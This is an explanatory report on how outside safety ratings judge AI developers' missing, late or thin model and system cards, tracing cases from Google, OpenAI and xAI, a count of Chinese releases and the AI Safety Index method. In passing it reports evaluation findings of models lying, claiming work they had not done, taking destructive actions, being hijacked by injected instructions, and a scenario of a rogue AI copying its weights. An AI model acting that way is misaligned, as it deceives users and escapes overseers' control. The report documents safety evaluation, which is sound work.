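# How AI developer ratings score missing, late and thin model cards and system cards

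## What the cards contain and what developers promised about them

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model is for, how well it performs, where it fails and how the developer tested it for safety. A system card does the same for the product people use, which is usually the model plus the filters, refusal rules and monitoring around it. In practice the two terms have become interchangeable. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) treats them as synonyms, and an xAI document from April 2026 has "System Card" on its title page but begins its second paragraph with "In this model card".

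Developers publish model cards and system cards mostly by choice, though some laws now require something similar. Several outside groups rate AI companies on safety, and they lower a company's rating when a card is missing, published weeks after the model, or nearly empty. To do that fairly, they need some idea of what a card should contain and what the companies promised to publish.

### From a two-page form to a safety report

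Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which most later writers date to its 2019 publication. A card was to be a short standard record accompanying a trained model, so that buyers, developers and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. The intended length was a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, numerical results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups and conditions across which performance might vary, such as a user's age or skin tone.

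The paper's two sample cards, described in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), covered a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Both are small systems with one job, and the natural worry is that they work worse for some people than for others. The worry about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is that it might help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or act against the people running it. The cards have changed to address these risks.

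xAI's card of April 2026 is a convenient specimen because it is short enough to describe whole. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) runs to eight pages with its references. It opens with languages, input types and intended uses, and with a warning against unsupervised use in medicine, law, finance or safety-critical systems. One paragraph deals with training, and there xAI identifies the data only as public, third-party or internally generated. Nearly everything after that is safety testing, in three parts.

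In the first part, xAI measured how often the model complied with requests it should refuse. In ordinary chat the rate rounded to zero, and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules) raised it to 0.02 at most. Results were worse when the model acted through tools. On AgentHarm, a public set of malicious assignments such as fraud and harassment, the violation rate was 0.30. On AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in the material a model reads can hijack it, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.33.

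The second part covers loss of control, in which xAI includes deception, flattery, overconfidence and sabotage. To test for deception, the testers put the model in a scenario where it has a reason to lie, then ask it in an independent scenario what it believes. They count a lie when the first answer contradicts a consistent belief. Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of the questions, compared with 43% for the older Grok 4.

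The third part contains the dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. xAI ran them without the safeguards. The model scored 0.54 on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory work, against a human baseline of 0.22, and solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. In the introduction, before any results, xAI gives its overall view that with safeguards the model does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations".

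The card also has gaps. xAI mentions outside evaluators three times without naming them or reporting what they found. It offers the model in single-agent and multi-agent modes but ran the dangerous-capability tests only on the single-agent mode. The card also doesn't compare performance between groups of people, which was the central concern of the 2019 proposal.

Other developers write more. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) adds evaluations of user wellbeing and a comprehensive alignment assessment, which examines whether the model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that findings from an outside tester, the non-profit METR, fit its own assessment, and it raises its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model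 cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that laboratories often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. The cards therefore do not yet allow the easy comparison between models that Mitchell and colleagues hoped for.

### The White House commitments

Two sets of voluntary promises supply most of the language that critics use when they accuse a company of a lapse. The earlier set dates from 21 July 2023, when, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) records, seven companies signed a list of eight commitments to the US government. The sixth concerns public reporting. In the text, which stands in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope".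 Each report should cover four things:

- the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that bear on where the model should be used
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave

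The scope clause limits the promise to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. "Current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, practically every major model of the past two years is in scope, since nearly all of them outperform GPT-4 as it was then. If it means the day of each release, a company that trails its rivals need not publish a report even for its best model. Nolan and Kahn take the scope to be models beyond the state of the art at the time, and judge that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would "almost certainly" qualify. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also describe the explicit focus on frontier models as a notable feature of the July text.

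Eight more companies signed in September 2023, under a different scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets their threshold at the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". Even a company far behind the frontier has therefore promised a report on each model that surpasses its own previous best. The two groups' reporting promises are worded identically but cover different sets of models. Apple joined in July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) does not specify which scope clause applies to it.

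Neither version sets a deadline for the reports. The introduction to the July text comes closest. There, the White House writes that companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and counts publishing test results as part of that duty, so the report should arguably come no later than the model. But the sixth commitment itself doesn't say this, and a company that publishes three weeks after launch can say it has kept the letter of its promise. In practice, developers typically publish cards alongside their frontier models, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

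The companies also wrote that they intend the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, so a company could later argue that a binding law has released it from the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is a little wider than the July 2023 scope because it includes models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them.

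The Seoul text is looser on reporting, however. Its signatories affirm a list of existing best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This phrase repeats the title of the White House commitment but omits the paragraph beneath it, which promised a report for each release and listed what the report would contain. Paragraph VII adds "public transparency on the implementation" of the risk assessments and thresholds set out in the preceding paragraphs, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Under the same paragraph, companies should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

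*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from the distinction between public and private disclosure. This distinction matters for ratings because a company with a thin public card may have told its government much more, which a rater working from public documents cannot see.

Under the Seoul text, each company was to publish a safety framework, a general policy on severe risks, by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Paragraph I also obliges the companies to assess risks before deployment, but the text sets no date for publishing the results in reports on individual models.

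Ten companies have signed both sets of commitments, counting the four that joined the Seoul list in February 2025. The table combines the seven names from ANSI, the eight in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Apple, the sixteen in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and the four later additions that MLex (2025) reported.

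| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Seoul only | 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |

xAI's position has drawn the most attention. Nolan reports that the company signed the Seoul commitments but did not publicly agree to the White House ones, so it never accepted the only text that includes a commitment to report on each release. Its critics therefore have to rely on the vaguer Seoul wording or on industry custom. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, appear on neither list of signatories.

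Neither text sets a penalty for a breach. When a British MP asked in July 2025 how the government would make the Seoul signatories keep their promises, the minister replied that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussion with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Apart from legal duties, any consequences for a company that breaks a promise come from journalists, customers and the people who compile ratings.

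### Omitted, late and thin cards

A documentation lapse is a release whose card fails a stated standard in at least one of these ways:

- An omitted card does not exist when the scorer looks. Example: in July 2025 xAI had released Grok 4 with no card.
- A late card appears after the release that it describes. Example: OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.
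- A thin card exists but leaves out information that the standard asks for. Example: critics faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 for its lack of length and detail.

A release can move from one class to another. xAI's Grok 4.20 card refers back to a "Grok 4 model card", so a scorer looking today would class Grok 4's card as late, whereas Nolan found none. Whether a card counts as thin depends on the standard used. The Grok 4.20 card touches on everything in the Seoul phrase about capabilities, limitations and uses, but it falls short of the White House list because it has no results on fairness or bias.

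### Five decisions behind every score

The promises leave so much open that anyone who scores a lapse has to answer five questions. Some scorers write rules to answer them, while others never raise them and so answer them implicitly through their scoring method.

1. The scorer chooses which releases to cover: every model, only those that advance the frontier, or one flagship per company. Experimental versions are the usual trouble. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro on its *Model cards* page, where a footnote explains that the company released it "as an experimental model only".

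2. The scorer chooses when the clock starts, which could be a limited preview, a launch in a consumer app or general availability to developers. In its card of 7 April 2026 xAI writes that Grok 4.20 is already "publicly available" through its web and mobile apps. On a strict reading that card may be late, though it contains no launch date from which to count. The other end of the count causes trouble too. Google DeepMind's list shows one date for each card, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in late March 2025, the date is 27 June 2025, marked as an update. Subtracting one from the other gives about three months, but that is the lag to the latest revision, and the first version may be much older.

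3. The scorer decides what counts as a card. The research firm SemiAnalysis adopted an unusually clear rule when it reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies, as The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It accepted only specific safety results for a named model, and rejected general claims that a company had evaluated or safety-trained its model. By that rule 31 releases passed, and nine of them had results out at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had something that did not qualify, and a looser rule might have let them in. The rule would also exclude the statement by xAI's safety adviser that the company had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4, since he gave no results. Versions complicate the matter further. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 card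 twice within days of first publishing it, correcting a benchmark score and, on one page, changing "model card" to "system card", so a scorer who grades content should record which version was graded.

4. The scorer sets the cost of the lapse. It might be a lost point on one item among dozens, a lower letter grade from a panel, or a mark beside the company's name with no number attached. The weight of the item matters as much as the rule, because a strict test with a tiny weight barely moves the total.

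5. The scorer decides whether publishing the card later lowers that cost, which is what cure means here. A scorer can restore everything, restore part or restore nothing. Many never choose. If a scorecard has a single item for whether a card exists, and its compiler checks that item on one day months after the release, a card that came five weeks late earns the same mark as one that came with the model. The method has then granted a full cure, even if nobody on the project meant to forgive lateness.

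## The record of missing and late cards since 2025

Arguments about late and missing cards often concern the same few releases by Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table lists dates for these releases and for some whose cards came on time. Lag is the time from the first day outside users could access the model to the date of its first card. For xAI's cards, this is the date on the document or in its file name, though xAI may have posted the file slightly later.

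| Release | First public access | First card | Lag (days) | State of the first card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 | System card | Card came with access for cheaper plans |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 0 | System card with four risk ratings | – |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 | Six pages, no mention of outside testers | "Experimental" release |
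| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | None | – | Some scores on a web page from May 2025 | "Not a frontier model" |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 | Technical safety report | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 42 | Tests in three risk categories | None given; an adviser said tests had taken place |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | 0 | Tests of both versions, with safeguards | – |
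| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2026 | 0 | Safety tests and alignment assessment | – |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | By 17 Feb 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | At least 49 | Eight pages, mostly safety tests | None given |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 Jul 2026 | 14 Jul 2026 | 6 | Capability benchmarks first, then safety tests | None given |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 | 0 | Corrected five days later | – |

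### Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and then writes a long report, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card on 25 February, the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. Nolan and Kahn count the card as late, which is right if it was due when the first paying users got access, but not if it was due at the wider rollout.

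Google's lapse a month later drew much more criticism. Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and on 25 March it made a version labelled "Experimental" free to anyone without publishing anything about safety testing. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives the most detailed timeline. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, so its verdicts are those of an advocate. Its dates are more dependable because they fit the reporting in Fortune magazine, and the group cites archived copies of Google's card from 17 April and 2 May.

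On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release. The two statements are compatible if Google meant to document the model once the experimental phase ended. But the label was Google's own description and did not limit who could use the model. OpenAI had also presented GPT-4.5 as unfinished in February, yet its *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the "research preview" for four kinds of severe risk, finding medium risk for weapons and persuasion and low risk for cyberattacks and autonomy.

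Google had still not published a card two weeks after the launch. Fortune had also asked whether Google had given the model for testing to the UK AI Security Institute, as it had with earlier Gemini models, or to the institute's American counterpart. Google did not answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety afterwards. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, was especially disappointed because Google and other companies had voluntarily agreed to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems, under the White House commitments and a code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted in October 2023.

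The card came on 16 April, together with a version called Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The lag is therefore zero if a scorer treats the Preview as the real release, and 22 days if the scorer counts from the day the public got access.

Publication did not end the criticism. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the card ran to six pages and that Bankston called the documentation "meager". He missed, among other things, the results of adversarial tests, such as attempts to get instructions for a bioweapon out of the model. He offered two readings of the gap:

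- Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, and still had not finished them in mid-April.
- Google had finished them, but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users.

The first reading contradicts the spokesperson's 2 April statement only if the tests Google ran before release included the ones Bankston was looking for. Outsiders could not tell which reading was right because the card lacked the relevant results. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report when the model family became fully available.

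The spokesperson also said that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried about what this would mean for fine-tuned versions, which a developer trains further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave quite differently from the original model, but under this policy they might never get results of their own.

On 28 April Google revised the card and added a mention of "third party external testers". A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the launch. According to PauseAI, none of the documents that Google published up to June named the testers or stated whether any government had taken part. A scorer who checked in mid-April, May and July would have found different documentation for the same model each time.

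### The letter from British parliamentarians

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on 29 August 2025 that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, which PauseAI published. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also said the first card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

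The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on all future releases. They also asked it to name the government agencies and independent parties that tested each release, and to say exactly when they did so. The request about deployment was aimed at the "experimental" label. Under the proposed definition, the model would have counted as deployed in March despite that label, because it was open to the public from its first day.

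A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, check the company's models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That answered the question Fortune had asked in the spring, 142 days after Nolan and Kahn reported that Google would not answer it. The spokesperson gave no dates or findings for the institute's tests and, in the parts of the reply that Nolan quotes, did not directly answer the three requests.

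How serious the breach was depends on which of the Seoul promises one reads. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. That caution is right, because Google says it did its testing beforehand and the text sets no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI says Google broke a different promise outright, to explain "how, if at all" outside actors such as governments take part in assessing risk, by not answering when reporters asked. The case against Google seems stronger here. Google could still have argued that the promise concerns its general procedures, so one explanation for the whole company would be enough, but for about five months after the launch it did not say publicly whether the British institute had tested this model.

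### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared, and said it would not publish a safety report for it. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April and published a technical safety report for them. Whether a model got a report therefore depended on OpenAI's own judgement of whether it was at the frontier.

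Unlike Google's explanation, OpenAI's did not imply that a card would come later. But Kahn and Nolan found a weakness in it. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. A more capable model might cross that level even if it was weaker than o3, and without a report nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had.

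A month later, in May 2025, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it posts test scores for its models and updates them over time. The hub gave GPT-4.1 its first published safety results, in four areas:

- refusing requests for harmful content
- resisting jailbreaks
- avoiding hallucinations, that is, invented facts
- following the right instruction when the developer's and the user's conflict

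These are results for a named model, so the release is now partly documented. But the four areas do not include the dangerous-capability evaluations that would have answered Kahn and Nolan's question, and the hub has no account of how OpenAI decided that the model was safe to release. Whether GPT-4.1's card should be classed as missing or as late and very thin depends on whether a row of scores on a shared page is a card.

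According to Kahn and Nolan, AI safety experts criticised the content of the card for Meta's Llama 4, released in early April 2025, which was similar in length and detail to the six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rating based only on whether and when a card came out would pass Llama 4 and fail Gemini, although readers learned about as much from one card as from the other.

### Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

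xAI launched Grok 4 late on Wednesday, 9 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). Earlier that week, the Grok chatbot on X, the social network xAI owns, had posted a series of antisemitic replies to users. Eight days after the launch, Nolan reported that xAI had still not published a card for the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but xAI had not published them.

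The first card is xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), whose file name is dated 20 August 2025, 42 days after 9 July. If xAI had posted an earlier version, the lag would be shorter, but still at least eight days, given what Nolan found on 17 July.

xAI sorts its tests in the card into three groups: the potential for abuse, "concerning propensities" in the model's own behaviour, and dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. It chose the tests by working back from scenarios. A terrorist group that wants help making a chemical weapon would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge. A rogue AI that tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's computers would need to manipulate people and hack systems. The card fits with Hendrycks's claim that xAI had tested the model, but it does not confirm it. xAI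 describes the methods and results in the card as its "current" ones, so a reader can't tell which tests it had run by the day of the launch.

Four months later, xAI published a model card on time. LLM Stats, a site that collects data on models, dates the release of Grok 4.1 to 17 November 2025, and the card's file name has the same date. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of both versions of the model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. xAI ran the tests with the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) that it uses in its products. The card also describes xAI's safeguards, including a new filter on what users type. It was more thorough in at least one respect than the later Grok 4.20 card, for which xAI ran most tests on only one of two modes.

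xAI was late again with the card for Grok 4.20, which is dated 7 April 2026 and gives no release date. *Grok 4.20* was already xAI's current model by 17 February, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*. The newsletter Creators’ AI's *Sonnet 4.6, Grok’s 4 Agents, and Meta’s Manus in Ads Manager* puts its launch in the same week as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither source is strong, but they agree, and together they put the lag at 49 days or slightly more, the longest in the table. The lag would be shorter if counted from a later stage of the rollout.

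Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same week, with a system card dated 17 February 2026. The card covers safety tests and an assessment of misaligned behaviour in unusual and extreme situations, and explains the decision to release the model under the company's own safety policy. Customers choosing between the two new models that week could read a safety assessment of Claude, but one for Grok was not available until April.

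### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. Under that name it released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in the summer of 2026, and the trade press accused it of releasing both without a card. The company's own documents show that Grok 4.5 lacked a card for its first few days, but that Grok 4.6 was released with one.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, announces that the model is available that day in the company's coding tool, through its API and in Cursor, a popular code editor. It includes no safety results and does not mention a card. It lists benchmark scores for rival models, some of which SpaceXAI took from the system cards that those models' developers had published. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, written a day later, notes that xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 and "nothing for 4.5 yet". The software engineer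 Osmani, who thought the model was a marked improvement, asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance, and advised readers in the meantime to consider where their data and users were located.

The sharpest criticism came from Park (2026), who wrote in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on the news site Forkast, that SpaceXAI had released the model "with no formal model card, no system card, and no safety benchmarks". She contrasted this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reached general availability on 9 July with a detailed system card. In that card, OpenAI described cases where the model claimed work it had not done, took destructive actions or went beyond what the user wanted. Park argued that people who let a model edit files and run code unattended need to know how it fails.

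She was right at launch, but SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, six days after the release. It addresses one of Park's points with an internal test of whether the model reports work it never did. Grok 4.5 scored 84% on that test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59%, where a higher score means fewer false claims. Forkast's story was still online without a correction on 10 September, so a scorer relying on the story then would have recorded the card as missing eight weeks after the card came out.

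The date of the card may have a legal explanation. Grok 4.5 was not available in the European Union at first, and in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) the company gives 14 July as the day it would place the model on the EU market. The card carries the same date. SpaceXAI doesn't say that it timed one to the other, but the match is suggestive. It also shows how much the lag depends on the clock start:

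- From the first release on 8 July, the card was six days late.
- From the European release, it was on time.
- From the arrival of the model in Grok's consumer apps, it was early, because SpaceXAI wrote in the card that it planned to add Grok 4.5 to those apps "at a later date".

SpaceXAI states that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, and its order reflects this, with coding and office benchmarks before safety. The safety half is still substantial, with results on hacking, biology, chemistry, jailbreaks, self-harm and flattery. Under jailbreak attacks, the model complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. It scored 65.5% on the virology troubleshooting test, compared with 54% for Grok 4.20.

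On 20 July SpaceXAI issued a revision that changed some of the scores and lists both the original date and the new one on its title page. In the first version Grok 4.5 led a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities with 80.4%, and Opus 4.8 had 0.0% because Anthropic's models had refused the task. The revision used figures from rivals' own cards, taken without safeguards where available. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and two other models moved ahead of Grok. The revision also seems to have introduced an error. It scores two models on a web-research test, and each score matches, to the decimal, the same model's score on an unrelated database test a page earlier. The first version had put both models near 85% on the web-research test.

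SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) described it as the second release in a row without a model card, which was either wrong or soon out of date. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August and was revised on 17 August. The date on the title page does not prove that the card was online that day, but the revision lists corrections to an earlier version, so some version of the card existed before 17 August. By the company's own dating the card was on time, and at worst it was a few days late.

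Forkast's mistake is understandable. In the safety section of SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company claims its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing", along with testing by third parties, but gives no results and names no card. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that no card existed. The card's content was also a problem, because the corrections of 17 August changed four results, including those on a hacking test, on self-harm and on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. Anyone who graded the safety results in the first week would have used numbers that the company later replaced.

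Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* points readers to an official model card for the next model in the series, with capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations. Earlier cards were late by 42 days for Grok 4, at least 49 days for Grok 4.20 and 6 days for Grok 4.5, while those for Grok 4.1 and 4.6 were on time by their own dates. xAI has improved unevenly since the summer of 2025, and all five of these earlier models now have cards.

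### The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese releases

Journalists look for cards on famous models from famous companies, so a lapse on a minor release, or at a company the Western press seldom covers, can go unreported. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to examine every model that nine Chinese developers had released from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The Indian Express lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

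Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers collected 857 releases, made up of 741 product models and 116 research models. For each, they recorded when it first appeared publicly, its licence and whether the company had released the weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

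The researchers counted a result if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about the named model and covered harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They excluded general claims of safety testing and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

The outcome was:

| Category | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
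| Model-specific safety result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Left over | 13 | 1.5% |

The 22 and the 13 are calculated from SemiAnalysis's published totals of 31 releases with a qualifying result, nine of them in time for launch, and 813 with no disclosure. Neither The Indian Express nor Arab48 explains the other 13. Judging by the exclusions, they may be releases with a general claim of safety testing, or variants whose main model had results of its own. DeepSeek, for example, writes in a general document about its models that it conducts safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but this statement includes no result for any release. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

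Of the American cases, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 would both qualify under the rule as releases with results published after launch, Grok 4 through its August 2025 card and GPT-4.1 through the scores on OpenAI's hub. Google's plan for one full report per model family would do badly, because each variant without its own results would be added to the 813.

The Gemini and Grok cases show that lapses happen at well-known companies, but not whether they are exceptions. The count shows that these nine developers normally disclosed no qualifying result, and very rarely had one at launch. Only 31 releases ever had one, and 22 of those, or about seven in ten, got it only after launch.

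The denominator is also the weakest part of the count. It includes research models, which few members of the public use. Excluding them would raise the share to 4.2% at most, and only if all 31 disclosures belonged to product models. The treatment of variants matters more. A company that releases one model in eight sizes and tests only the largest scores one out of eight, while a rival that releases only the large model scores one out of one for the same amount of testing. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and divide their releases differently. A total that runs back to 2021 also mixes recent models with ones from years when hardly any developer published dangerous-capability tests.

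A developer that publishes no test result may still have run the test. Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a Reuters report, that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure and not what companies did internally. No comparable figure exists for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published cards for some of their major models, but nobody has checked all of their releases, including small variants, in the same way. The American share would very probably be higher. Nobody knows by how much, and the table can't be used to estimate it, because journalists picked most of its cases for being prominent or for being lapses.

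Seven of the nine companies had also made no international pledge of the kind critics accused Google of breaking. Only MiniMax and Z.AI (as Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the nine signed the White House commitments. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

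SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The problem of small variants doesn't affect this finding, because it concerns only the strongest models. xAI's Grok 4.20 card has results in all three areas, although it was late and only eight pages long.

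## Expert panels: the AI Safety Index

SemiAnalysis looked at one release at a time. A company rating has to combine every release into one verdict, which can hide a lapse on a single model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, has published such a rating, the AI Safety Index, twice a year since December 2024. Although the institute has its own views on AI and ran a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, it leaves the grading to a panel of outside experts.

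### How the panel reaches a grade

The July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covers seven companies. The institute and its panel graded them in four steps:

1. The institute's staff chose 33 indicators and sorted them into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing.
2. From 24 March to 24 June 2025 the staff collected evidence on each indicator, mostly from documents that the companies had published. They also sent out a survey of 34 questions, which three of the seven companies answered. They arranged the evidence on grading sheets, one per domain, with an entry for each company.
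3. Six reviewers, most of them academics, received the sheets on 24 June and had until 9 July to finish. Each took only domains close to their own expertise, and gave every company one letter from A+ to F for the domain as a whole.
4. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

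Reviewers grade each domain as a whole, and the institute sets no weights for the indicators within it. Two reviewers with the same information can therefore base their Risk Assessment grades on different indicators, one on outside testing and the other on the company's own tests. All reviewers use the same written scale for each domain. In Risk Assessment, an A means "very high confidence" that the company would detect dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm, and an F means there is no credible basis for detecting them.

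The six domains count equally toward a company's overall score. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 1.8 for Risk Assessment, 2.5 for Current Harms, 1.5 for Safety Frameworks, 0.77 for Existential Safety, 1.0 for Governance & Accountability and 3.0 for Information Sharing. The average is 1.76, which matches the overall score that the institute published. Averaging the domain scores also gives the published overall scores for the other six companies.

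The institute then turns the score back into a letter, apparently by rounding down. Google's 1.76 became a C- because it is above the 1.7 needed for a C- but below the 2.0 needed for a C. A very small change near a boundary can therefore change the letter. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the December 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) to 2.28 in the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026), which lowered its grade from C+ to C.

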